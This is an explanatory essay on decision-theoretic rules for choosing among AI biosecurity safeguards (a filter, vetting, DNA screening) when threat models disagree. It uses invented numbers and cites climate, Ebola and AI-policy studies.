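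Manski doesn't think violating the principle is reason enough to reject the rule. In the rule's favor, when it picks a single winner, no other option on the list does at least as well under every model and better under at least one. Someone could also argue that D is relevant because it shows the company could prevent many more deaths from novices than it had thought. That argument is reasonable if others will judge the company by how close it came to the best available result, but much weaker if the company just wants to save lives, since screening averts as many deaths with D on the list as without it.

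With equal weights, D averts 650 deaths on average, more than any other safeguard. But minimax regret rules it out because it does nothing against experts.

Choosing a different formula for combining regrets doesn't solve the problem. Anderson and Zachary prove that, with three or more options, any rule that minimizes a continuous function of the regrets and obeys the independence principle is equivalent to averaging with some set of weights. They also consider measuring regret against the median option instead of the best one, which makes extreme decoys less effective. But in the running example, adding D would still move the choice from screening to the filter.

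The dependence on other options is limited, because minimax regret satisfies a weaker principle that *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) calls independence of never strictly optimal alternatives. If, under each model, some existing option does at least as well as a new one, adding the new option can't change the choice unless it is itself chosen. A reviewer therefore only has to worry about missing options that would beat all the others under some model, and there are none if the list already includes the best available safeguard for each model.

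### Extreme models

Worst-case rules don't account for how likely each model is, so one extreme model can decide the result. Suppose the analyst adds a third model, the version of expert acceleration with stakes ten times larger. The largest regrets become 6,000 for the filter, 700 for vetting and 3,000 for screening, so vetting is the choice under minimax regret. That would be true whether the company gave the new model a 50% or a 1% chance. With weights of 69% for novice uplift, 30% for the original expert model and 1% for the extreme one, the filter would avert an average of 661 deaths and vetting only 418.

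*The Scenario Culture* makes this objection too, and it is much stronger here. Leaving out the extreme model doesn't avoid the problem, because that amounts to giving it a weight of zero. Anderson and Zachary conclude that planners who use these rules to avoid arbitrary probabilities often choose their scenarios just as arbitrarily.

In 2015 National Grid, Britain's electricity system operator, used minimax regret to recommend how much generating capacity the country should secure for the winter of 2019–20. It considered 19 scenarios and recommended 47.9 gigawatts. Zachary showed that two minor variants among them, one with low demand and one with cold weather, essentially determined the answer. The other 17 could have changed considerably without affecting the recommendation, as long as none became more extreme than those two.

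In this case the rule did no harm, since equal weights on all 19 scenarios would have led to buying 48.0 gigawatts of capacity. Zachary attributes this partly to how evenly the scenarios were spaced between the extremes. His proof that two scenarios decide the answer applies to choices along a single scale, such as how much capacity to buy, and doesn't cover a choice between different kinds of safeguard. But an analyst can still find the decisive models by removing each in turn and seeing whether the choice changes. Both models in the original two-model example are decisive, because removing the expert-acceleration model makes the filter the best choice and removing the novice-uplift model makes vetting the best.

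As a compromise, Anderson and Zachary suggest limiting the weights without fixing them. Suppose the advisers can't agree on p but agree that the extreme model deserves no more than 1%. The analyst then finds the largest average regret each safeguard could have under the permitted weights. This is 654 for the filter, 700 for vetting and 426 for screening, so screening comes first again. It would stay first with any limit up to about 11%. The advisers would probably find it easier to agree that the extreme model has less than a one-in-ten chance than to settle on an exact figure.

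### Weights with a penalty for spread

Some companies will have weights for the models but not fully trust them. *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2005) proposes a rule for this case that uses the weights but penalizes options whose results vary a lot from model to model.

"Ambiguity" here means doubt about which probabilities are right. Economists often illustrate it with an urn in which a third of the balls are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that less than a third of the balls are black, and the second that less than a third are yellow. But black and yellow make up two thirds of the urn, so no single set of probabilities fits both preferences. These people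 seem to avoid bets with unknown odds.

For a set of threat models, the rule is:

**value of a safeguard = sum over models of (model weight × φ(expected utility in that model))**

The weights represent the company's beliefs about which model is right, and the function φ represents how much it dislikes not knowing. If φ is a straight line, the rule is ordinary averaging. If φ is concave, meaning it flattens as results improve, a bad result under one model counts for more than an equally large good result under another.

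A simple version for deaths is to square the residual harm under each model and choose the safeguard with the lowest weighted average. With equal weights, the filter scores 1,010,000, screening 1,305,000 and vetting 1,665,000, so we would choose the filter. The filter also has the lowest plain average, but screening and vetting tie on that measure at 1,050 deaths. Squaring ranks vetting below screening because vetting's outcomes are further apart. It leaves either 1,800 or 300 deaths, depending on the model, while screening leaves 1,500 or 600.

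Squaring can change which safeguard ranks first at other weights. Vetting then leads up to about p = 0.21, screening from there to about 0.30, and the filter above that, rather than the lead switching once from vetting to the filter at p = 0.46.

Higher powers penalize bad results more heavily. The next table assumes the company is 90% sure that experts are the danger. Each figure is the number of deaths that, if it were certain, would score the same under the rule as the safeguard's uncertain result.

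| Penalty (invented numbers, p = 0.1) | Filter | Vetting | Screening | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 920 | 450 | 690 | Vetting |
| Squares | 922 | 636 | 741 | Vetting |
| Cubes | 924 | 847 | 810 | Screening |
| Fifth powers | 929 | 1,136 | 963 | Filter |

As the power rises, the rule gets closer to minimizing the largest residual harm. Klibanoff and colleagues similarly describe maximin as the extreme case of their model, with infinite aversion to ambiguity. Such caution can lead to many more deaths. At p = 0.1, the filter averts an average of 180 deaths a year and vetting averts 650, so a company that used fifth powers would choose the filter and avert 470 fewer.

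This version also depends on the baselines because it uses residual harm. With equal weights, the analyst would pick screening if she instead chose the safeguard with the highest average square root of deaths averted.

It isn't clear that a company or government should dislike ambiguity just because many people do. Klibanoff and colleagues acknowledge that whether anyone should is debatable. Squaring also makes each extra death count six times as much when 1,800 people die as when 300 do. That might be reasonable if large disasters cause extra damage, such as by overwhelming hospitals, but the analyst could add that damage directly to the harm figures, where people can check it.

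Denti and Pomatto (2022) later gave the rule a new foundation in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*. They also studied a special case in which the decision-maker believes data could reveal the true probabilities. That is hard to believe about AI misuse, because so few biological attacks are on record.

### Meeting a target in most cases

Robust decision making involves testing each option under many combinations of assumptions to find where it fails. Researchers have used it for water supplies, energy and coastal flooding. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) describes its advantage as keeping information that an average would lose. In one common version, the analyst sets a target, looks for an option that meets it in most cases, and then describes the cases where it doesn't.

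Suppose the company wants to avert at least 300 deaths a year. The analyst considers both threat models, with and without an equally capable AI model that anyone can use freely, and with and without DNA suppliers that don't screen, which makes eight cases. She assumes that the free AI model would cut the filter's figures to a quarter and vetting's to half, and that the unscreened suppliers would cut screening's to a quarter.

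| Safeguard (invented numbers) | Cases in which it averts at least 300 deaths | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | 2 of 8 | Experts are the danger, or attackers can use the free AI model |
| Vetting | 4 of 8 | Novices are the danger |
| Screening | 4 of 8 | Attackers can find a supplier that doesn't screen |

Vetting and screening tie, but the last column gives the company a reason to prefer screening. The company can't choose who the attackers are, but it could lobby for a law requiring every supplier to screen, an option that none of the worst-case rules would have revealed.

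The result depends heavily on the target. Screening would still pass four cases whether the company set the target at 400 or 150, but vetting would pass only two at 400 and six at 150. Counting cases also gives each one equal weight, so an analyst could raise screening's count by adding more cases in which every supplier screens. The description of where each safeguard fails is therefore more useful than the count.

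### A test on 100 climate models

Climate economists have the same difficulty with rival models, and Rennels and colleagues applied minimax regret to it on a large scale in July 2026. They built 100 models by combining interchangeable parts from the published literature:

- five projections of population, economic growth and emissions
- two models of how the climate responds
- two assumptions about when it will become possible to remove more carbon dioxide than people emit
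- five estimates of the economic damage from warming

For each of 100 models, they calculated the path of emissions cuts that would maximize expected welfare, averaging over the model's uncertain numbers. They then tested every path in every model and chose the path whose largest regret in any model was smallest.

The winning path reaches net-zero emissions in 2050, earlier than about 80% of the candidates. Its peak warming averages 2.2°C across the models and never exceeds 2.6°C, compared with an average of 2.6°C and a maximum of 5°C across all 10,000 combinations of path and model.

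The path ranks first because cutting emissions too little is much worse than cutting them too much. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than the ideal amount caused about four times as much regret, on average, as emitting 500 billion tonnes less, and about fifteen times as much in the worst cases. The highest regrets came mostly from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth, so a few pessimistic models strongly influenced the choice.

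Rennels and colleagues conclude that minimizing regret leads to faster cuts than averaging does. As evidence, they report that the path with the best equal-weight average reaches zero nearly 30 years later than the minimax regret winner. But they found that path through a separate search, and it wasn't among the 100 candidates. The candidate with the smallest average regret also reached zero in 2050, and Anderson and Zachary show that minimizing average regret is the same as averaging with equal weights. So averaging and minimax regret gave the same date when applied to the same candidates, although the paths differed after 2050.

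The 30-year gap therefore reflects a different set of options as well as a different rule. Rennels and colleagues didn't calculate the slower path's largest regret, so that path might have beaten the winner. Adding it couldn't have changed how the other paths ranked against each other, because the list already included the best path for every model.

An analyst of AI safeguards could copy much of this design. She could build threat models from interchangeable assumptions about who attacks, which steps AI makes easier, what other AI is available and how deadly an attack would be. She could then test every safeguard under every combination of assumptions, find which assumptions cause the most regret, and study those first. The safeguards she tests should include the best one for each model, as the climate researchers' tests did.

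The lesson about acting more aggressively carries over less well. Emissions cuts lie on a single scale, and cutting too little is much more dangerous than cutting too much. A filter and vetting are different kinds of measure, and their largest regrets in the running example, 600 and 700, are nearly equal, so precaution alone doesn't favor either one unless experts could build a far deadlier weapon. The climate models are also built from published research, much of it fitted to data, whereas most numbers in a threat model are guesses. The study also assumes that policymakers choose once and learn nothing afterward, while an AI company can change its safeguards within months.

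### Deciding which rule to use

An analyst should choose the rule before calculating anything. If she tries every rule, she can make a case for any of the three safeguards. Minimizing the largest residual harm favors the filter, minimizing the largest regret favors screening, and adding the extreme model favors vetting.

| Rule | When it is defensible | What a reviewer should ask to see |
|---|---|---|
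| Maximin on deaths averted | The company must guarantee a minimum benefit | The evidence for each safeguard's worst figure |
| Smallest largest residual harm | Society couldn't absorb harm above some level | Where that level and the baselines come from, and the choice under other baselines |
| Minimax regret | Nobody can defend a set of weights, and the list of options is complete | Every option considered, and the choice after removing each option and each model |
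| Smooth ambiguity | The company has weights but doubts them | The weights, the reason for the penalty, and the choice without it |
| Robust decision making | The target has an independent justification, and the company can still improve its options | When the company set the target, and every case in which the chosen safeguard misses it |

Whichever rule a reviewer uses, they should also calculate how many lives the robust choice gives up on average at several values of p. Screening gives up few near the break-even weight. If p is 0.9, however, the filter averts an average of 820 deaths a year and screening averts 490, so a company that chose screening would give up an average of 330 lives a year in case a model it thinks is probably wrong turns out to be right.

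## What to do when the models disagree about the top safeguard

If one threat model favors the filter and another favors vetting, a company can work through the disagreement in this order:

1. Check that the disagreement is real by having every analyst use the same costs, measure of harm and baseline.
2. Ask whether the plausible weights fall on both sides of the break-even weight, at which the two safeguards avert the same harm on average.
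3. If they all fall on one side, buy the safeguard that leads there.
4. If they fall on both sides, split the budget, pay for information, or take a step that the company can reverse.
5. Record the decision, the dissent and what would reopen the question.

The options in step 4 work well together. A company might split its budget now, run a study and move the money when the results come in.

### Checking that the disagreement is real

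Analysts can agree about who the attackers are and still recommend different safeguards because they disagree about what a safeguard costs. Suppose, in an invented example, that two advisers both set p, the weight on the novice-uplift model, at 0.45. The first assumes that vetting means checking documents. Vetting then averts an average of 475 deaths a year and the filter averts 460, so the first adviser recommends vetting. The second assumes that vetting means interviews, which cost twice as much. For the same money, vetting then averts about 238 deaths, so she recommends the filter.

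The size of the budget can also change which disagreements affect the choice. *Concurrent assessment of epidemiological and operational uncertainties for optimal outbreak control* (Li, Ferrari and colleagues, 2019) compared three ways of controlling Ebola: reducing transmission in the community, improving hospital care and making funerals safer. It used 37 published models of the disease and 27 combinations of assumptions about how quickly each measure's effect grows with spending. When the budget was small, the best measure often depended on those spending assumptions, but when it was large, they made little difference and the choice depended mainly on the disease model.

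Analysts should also agree on what date they are planning for. One who relies on trials of mid-2025 AI and one who is planning for the AI of 2028 could recommend different safeguards without disagreeing about any fact. Finally, analysts need to agree on which safeguards are already in place.

### Whether the weights matter

The break-even weight in the running example is about 0.46. If the advisers' estimates of p run from 0.55 to 0.9, the company should buy the filter without settling on a value of p. If they run from 0.3 to 0.7, the choice depends on which advisers it believes.

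A range can also include the break-even weight without the choice of safeguard mattering much. If everyone puts p between 0.42 and 0.50, the wrong choice between the filter and vetting leads to at most about 54 extra deaths a year on average, much less than the 1,300-death swing between the two models. The company might reasonably pick either one and spend its time checking the figures.

### Splitting the budget

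If each safeguard's effect is proportional to the money spent on it, a company that splits its budget equally between the filter and vetting gets, from each, half the effect that the full budget would have.

| How the company spends its budget (invented numbers) | Deaths averted, novice-uplift | Deaths averted, expert-acceleration | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the filter | 900 | 100 | 600 |
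| 54% filter, 46% vetting | 577 | 377 | 323 |
| 50% filter, 50% vetting | 550 | 400 | 350 |
| 46% filter, 54% vetting | 522 | 424 | 378 |
| All on vetting | 200 | 700 | 700 |
| All on screening | 500 | 400 | 400 |

The even split prevents at least as many deaths as screening under both models, and the 46/54 split prevents more than screening under both. Screening is therefore a poor compromise if the company can divide its money, although it looked like the natural one when the company could buy only one safeguard.

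The smallest possible largest regret comes from making the regrets under the two models equal. If a is the filter's share, regret is 700(1 − a) under the novice-uplift model and 600a under the expert-acceleration model. They are equal when a is 7/13, or about 54%, and both are then 323. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives the general formula:

**smallest largest regret = (A's lead × B's lead) ÷ (A's lead + B's lead)**

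Each safeguard's lead is its advantage under the model that favors it, so the result here is 700 × 600 ÷ 1,300, or about 323. If the company had to choose only the filter or only vetting, its best possible result would be 600.

In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski defends this kind of diversification as a way to balance two errors, choosing A when B is better and choosing B when A is better. A split commits both errors, but each is smaller. This provides insurance, but the split averts fewer deaths on average. With equal weights, the even split averts an average of 475 deaths and the filter alone averts 500. At p = 0.9, the split averts 535 and the filter 820. A company with good reason to be that confident shouldn't split.

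### Why a mixture beats screening

Screening doesn't have the highest average at any value of p, so some mixture beats it. This follows from the Wald–Pearce lemma. If an option isn't best at any set of weights, some mixture of the other options does better under every model. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (de Oliveira and Lamba, 2025) extends the lemma to sequences of choices.

The reason is visible on a graph that plots each safeguard as a point, with deaths averted under the novice-uplift model on the horizontal axis and under the expert-acceleration model on the vertical axis. All the splits between the filter and vetting lie on the straight line that joins their points. At 500 deaths averted on the novice axis, that line is at about 443 on the expert axis, and screening is below it at 400. If screening were above the line, it would lead at some value of p, and no split of the other two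 would beat it under both models.

Strictly, a mixture in the lemma is a random choice, such as a coin toss between the filter and vetting. Its results are averages over the possible outcomes, and after the toss the company would have only one of the two safeguards. Splitting the budget guarantees the average result only if half the money buys half the effect. There are three common reasons why it might not.

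Fixed costs can make splitting the budget less effective. *Rationing in an era of multiple tight constraints* notes that health spending is lumpy because services can't buy part of an MRI scanner. Vetting could be similar if the company had to build an identity system before it could check anyone. Suppose that system takes the first 30% of vetting's full cost and averts no deaths by itself. Half the budget then buys only two sevenths of vetting's effect. In our invented figures, the even split averts 507 deaths under the novice-uplift model and 250 under the expert-acceleration model. With this fixed cost, no split between the filter and vetting matches screening under both models.

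Overlap between the filter and vetting also weakens a split. If the analyst allows for it by multiplying the shares of harm that each leaves, the even split averts 528 and 383 deaths under the two models, and does worse than screening under the expert-acceleration model. A split with 46.5% on the filter still beats screening under both models, but only by three or four deaths, so slightly more overlap would remove the advantage.

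Diminishing returns favor splitting the budget, and they can make screening worth funding even though it never ranks first on its own. Suppose each safeguard's effect grows with the square root of spending, so half the budget buys 71% of the full effect and a third buys 58%. After allowing for overlap, an even split between the filter and vetting averts 733 deaths under one model and 531 under the other. An even three-way split that adds screening averts 806 and 568.

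### What it is worth to know which model is right

Information is worth gathering if it could lead to a better choice. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* distinguishes the expected value of perfect information, which is the gain from removing all the uncertainty, from the expected value of sample information, which is the gain from one particular study.

If the company gave the two models equal weight, it would buy the filter and avert an average of 500 deaths a year in this invented example. If it knew which model was right, it would avert 900 with the filter in one case and 700 with vetting in the other, an average of 800. Perfect information would therefore avert 300 more deaths a year on average, and no study of which model is right could add more than that.

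A real study would be less reliable. Suppose it reports large novice uplift with probability 0.8 if the novice-uplift model is right and 0.3 if the expert-acceleration model is right. If the two models start with equal weights, the chance of that report is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.55. By Bayes' theorem, the new weight on the novice-uplift model is 0.4 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.73. The same method gives the new weight if the study doesn't report large uplift.

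| What the study reports (invented numbers) | Chance | New value of p | Filter's average | Vetting's average | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large novice uplift | 0.55 | 0.73 | 682 | 336 | Filter |
| No large novice uplift | 0.45 | 0.22 | 278 | 589 | Vetting |

With the study, the company can expect to avert 0.55 × 682 + 0.45 × 589, or 640 deaths a year, compared with 500 without it. The gain of 140 deaths averted a year is a little under half the value of perfect information.

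The same study could not change the choice of a company that started at p = 0.9, because a report of no large uplift would lower p only to 0.72, and the filter would still rank first. The study can change the choice only if p starts between about 0.24 and 0.75. Before paying for any research, a company should therefore ask what it would do after each possible result. If it would do the same thing every time, it doesn't need the study for this decision.

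### The cost of waiting

Those 140 deaths a year begin only when the study ends. Suppose that after three years AI will have changed too much for the choice to matter. The table leaves out the cost of the study and of switching safeguards.

| Deaths averted over three years (invented numbers, equal weights) | Study takes six months | Study takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the filter and skip the study | 1,500 | 1,500 |
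| Buy nothing until the study ends | 1,600 | 1,280 |
| Buy the filter now and switch if the study favors vetting | 1,850 | 1,780 |

Waiting for a six-month study is slightly better than skipping it, but waiting for a year-long study is worse than skipping it. The best option is to act at once and switch later if necessary, unless switching is expensive. If the models are weighted equally, the company has a 45% chance of having to switch.

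De Oliveira and Lamba use a similar example to ask when waiting is defensible at all. A firm can bet on one of two technologies, and earns 5 if it is right and 3 if it is wrong. If it waits, it might learn which is right, but delay shrinks whatever it earns. Waiting is defensible only if at least four fifths of the payoff survives, because an even random choice between the technologies today earns an average of 4 whichever is right. Comparing waiting only with the 3 the firm can be sure of today would set the threshold too low, at three fifths.

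By the same reasoning, if the study took up more than about 41% of the period, the company would be wrong to buy nothing in the meantime, whatever the value of p and even if the study gave a perfect answer. Putting 48% of the budget into the filter immediately and the rest into vetting would do better under both models.

### Which uncertainty to study

A study could address more than the threat model. Li and colleagues calculated the value of learning which of the 37 Ebola models was right, of learning how spending affects each measure, and of learning both. They gave all the models equal weight and simulated outbreaks in a population of 10,000.

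| Budget | Expected cases without more information | Cases avoided by learning the right model | By learning how spending affects each measure | By learning both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,829 | 185 | 206 | 343 |
| Medium | 881 | 296 | 115 | 366 |
| High | 621 | 326 | 30 | 356 |

In Li and colleagues' study, information would prevent nearly the same number of cases under the high budget as under the low one. They conclude that it is worth more when budgets are larger, because it would cut cases by 57% under the high budget and 19% under the low one, but the percentage is higher mainly because a bigger budget leaves fewer cases to begin with. Their more useful finding for someone choosing a study is that the budget affects which kind of information matters. Under the low budget, learning what each measure could achieve was at least as valuable as learning how the disease spread.

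A company with a small safety budget might therefore do better to test how many experts its vetting would catch than to commission a large trial of who gains from AI. The vetting test would probably also be cheaper. Price and colleagues provide a formula for the value of perfect information that works on averaged models. An analyst can use it to compare the two kinds of study on the same scale when the rival models are the main obstacle.

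### A trial that could separate the threat models

Existing trials have tested novices in the laboratory and experts mostly on paper, so no single trial compares them. A better design would recruit both, randomly assign half of each group to use AI, and give everyone the same harmless laboratory tasks. Each threat model predicts a different result: AI helps mainly novices, mainly experts or neither group. People with some laboratory training could form a third group.

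The tasks have to be hard enough that experts sometimes fail, or AI couldn't raise their success rate. That probably means choosing tasks outside their specialty. The researchers should also record how long each step takes, because AI could make an expert faster without changing whether they finish.

Such a trial would need about 90 experts with AI and 90 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in their success rate from 30% to 50%, by the standard formula. Detecting a rise from 7% to 14% among novices would take about 300 in each group. Recruiting the experts would be the hard part. According to *Review of the CB risk determination*, only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons when Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5.1. The review recommends that Anthropic enlist more. It also recommends developing automated tests, because studies that depend on experts' time may be out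 of date before they finish.

The company should decide how it will interpret the results before it sees them. Active Site did something like this when it asked the Forecasting Research Institute to record how various results would change people's estimates of biological risk. Someone also has to estimate the 0.8 and 0.3 in the calculation above in advance, and could do so by asking similar questions. Parry and colleagues found that respondents' estimates of outbreak risk fell into a much narrower range after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Seeing the forecasts makes the agreement harder to interpret, because respondents may have moved toward the group rather than the evidence.

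### Plans with triggers

Policy researchers use the term dynamic adaptive planning for an approach that leaves some decisions for later. The planner takes a first step, lists the assumptions behind it, chooses measurements that would show whether those assumptions are failing, and decides in advance which values would trigger a change. London's long-term flood plan, Thames Estuary 2100, follows this approach by tying the timing of later defenses to sea-level rise and other indicators.

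In the running example, the company could begin with the even split and set these triggers:

| What the company watches (invented plan) | Trigger | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| A trial of novices and experts | The results move p above 0.6 or below 0.35 | Puts most of the budget into the filter or vetting |
| Free AI models without safeguards | One matches the company's best model on a fixed set of biology tests | Moves most of the budget to screening |
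| Tests of the vetting process | More than a third of mock applicants who should fail get through | Pays for interviews or moves the money elsewhere |

The gap between 0.35 and 0.6 keeps the company from switching back and forth each time p crosses 0.46. It also allows for the cost of switching.

Anthropic set a numerical trigger for its stronger biological safeguards. In a trial, people had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the trigger was a score 2.8 times as high with Claude as without it. With Claude Opus 4, the score was 2.53 times as high. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway, because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them. That seems right, because the score was 63% with AI, give or take 13 points, and 25% without it, so the true ratio could easily have been above 2.8. A developer that sets a trigger should also specify what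 it will do if the measurement is too imprecise to show whether the trigger has been reached.

It should also say whether a forecast counts. Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company told investors on November 10 it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models and not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold. The two statements are consistent, but a reader who knew only the threshold couldn't have predicted which kind of evidence would count. For safeguards that take months to build, acting on a forecast is usually better, since the observation may come too late.

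Other Anthropic commitments are closer to a list of things to watch. In its February risk report, the company promised to monitor changes in the number of potential attackers and in how long they would need access to a model to benefit from it, but gave no values that would trigger action. It also described filters against novel weapons as a possibility for later, and warned that blocking everything relevant could hold back beneficial research. Deferring a safeguard can be sensible, but without a stated trigger, outsiders can't tell whether the company is following a plan or deciding as it goes.

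A monitoring plan also misses whatever its designers didn't think to check. In February, Anthropic said it regularly tested whether its filters blocked the same content on its own platform and two cloud services. Those tests didn't prevent the eleven-month lapse on the feedback platforms that The Next Web described. If a company chose the filter assuming it was always running, it should reconsider that choice after a lapse that long, even if no one exploited it.

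Finally, the owner of a trigger can usually rewrite it, as Anthropic did with its thresholds for novel weapons and automated AI research between its February and August reports. Some revision is inevitable when the threat is poorly understood, and publishing the changes is a partial protection. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* goes further by keeping the original text of goals that the company has finished or significantly changed, so readers can check the results against what it originally promised. For example, in February Anthropic set a goal to build, by January 1, 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks that matched the outsiders it pays to look for them. It recorded the goal as complete in October.

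### Reversible and irreversible steps

A company that expects to learn more should prefer steps it can undo. On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), and it can end the pause whenever it likes. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) for slowing AI development rather than stopping it altogether, which he calls infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. As his objection shows, reversible steps also have costs, and a company may not be able to regain the time it loses.

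Releasing a model's weights is different, because nobody can recall the copies. Suppose the company in the running example is considering a release, and no equally capable model is available for free. As before, a free model without safeguards would make screening the best safeguard under both threat models.

| Average deaths averted a year (invented numbers, equal weights) | Company keeps the weights | Company releases them | Loss from release |
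|---|---|---|---|
| It never learns which model is right | 500 | 450 | 50 |
| It runs the imperfect study | 640 | 450 | 190 |
| It learns which model is right | 800 | 450 | 350 |

Comparing only today's best choices would put the loss at 50 deaths a year. The real loss could be several times larger, because release also makes anything the company learns later useless. After release, the company would buy screening whichever model turned out to be right.

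A company that keeps a model's weights now can usually release them next year, so it should require stronger evidence for release than for a step it could reverse. The comparison should also include the benefits of release, which can help researchers and smaller companies. Release changes much less if an equally capable model is already free.

### Who should decide

Analysts who can't agree on p shouldn't settle it by voting. A better starting point is Manski's division of labor, in which society decides what counts as a good outcome and researchers list the theories that are credible given the evidence. He adds that when no option is best under every theory, a choice can be called reasonable but not optimal. The choice again belongs to someone accountable for it, such as a chief executive.

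A chief executive has a conflict of interest because a weaker filter or an earlier release may bring in more money. If the company can reverse a decision, letting outsiders see the reasoning may be enough. Amodei's essay proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators with employee-level access inside AI companies. These evaluators could check whether the company left out a credible model or changed a figure after seeing the result. If a decision is irreversible and puts the public at risk, there is a good case for requiring the consent of someone who doesn't profit from it, such as a regulator.

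The decision record should let a newcomer reconstruct the choice and see when to revisit it.

| Entry | What it might contain in the running example (invented) |
|---|---|
| Decision | An even split between the filter and vetting for one year, with the name of the executive who chose it |
| Figures | Deaths averted by each safeguard under each model, with costs, baselines and sources |
| Weights | Each adviser's range for p and the reasons for it, not only the average |
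| Rule | Smallest largest regret, chosen before anyone ran the numbers, with overlap and fixed costs checked |
| What the choice gives up | 25 deaths a year on average at p = 0.5, and 285 at p = 0.9 |
| Dissent | The strongest case for another choice, in the dissenter's own words, and what evidence would support it |
| Triggers | The values that reopen the decision, who checks them and how often |
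| Omissions | Attackers, safeguards and models that the analysts considered and left out |

The last entry matters because decision theory works only with the possibilities someone has listed. As Manski points out, it cannot handle a theory nobody has thought of yet. A record of what the analysts excluded at least makes it easier to notice when an event fits none of their models.

### Which minority model to protect

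A vote among models can give a different answer from an average of their results, because a vote counts a narrow win and a large one equally. On the low budget in the Ebola study, safer funerals were the best measure in 22 of the 37 models, averaged over the spending assumptions. But when Li and colleagues averaged over the models as well, reducing community transmission led to the fewest cases. The result of a vote also depends on which models are included. Manski notes that studies of future climate often include whichever models their teams choose to submit, a practice that one climate scientist has called "model democracy".

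Suppose four of the company's five advisers are sure that novices are the danger, and the fifth thinks experts could do ten times the damage assumed in the original expert-acceleration model. The filter would win a vote four to one. But if the company weights each adviser's model at 20%, vetting averts an average of 1,560 deaths a year and the filter averts 920. The fifth adviser may well be wrong about the damage, but the company shouldn't dismiss a model that predicts so much harm just because only one adviser holds it.

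Not every minority view can have this protection, or anyone could influence the budget by imagining a worse disaster. A model deserves protection if it would change the choice, if ignoring it could do severe or permanent harm, and if its supporters can describe a mechanism and name evidence that would count against it. A protected model should stay in the table and get its own test or trigger, and perhaps a small share of the budget, but not a veto.

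In a company where most people believed the physical-bottleneck model, Brent and McKelvey (2025) would be good candidates. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* argues that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier and may create a false sense of security. One of its examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. A single case involving chemistry is weak evidence about growing a virus, and it doesn't show how many others tried and failed. But if they are right, a company that trusted the bottleneck would have left out the safeguards it most needed. A laboratory trial that let beginners keep trying for a year could test their claim. If nearly all of them still failed with the best AI available, the company could reasonably move the money elsewhere.
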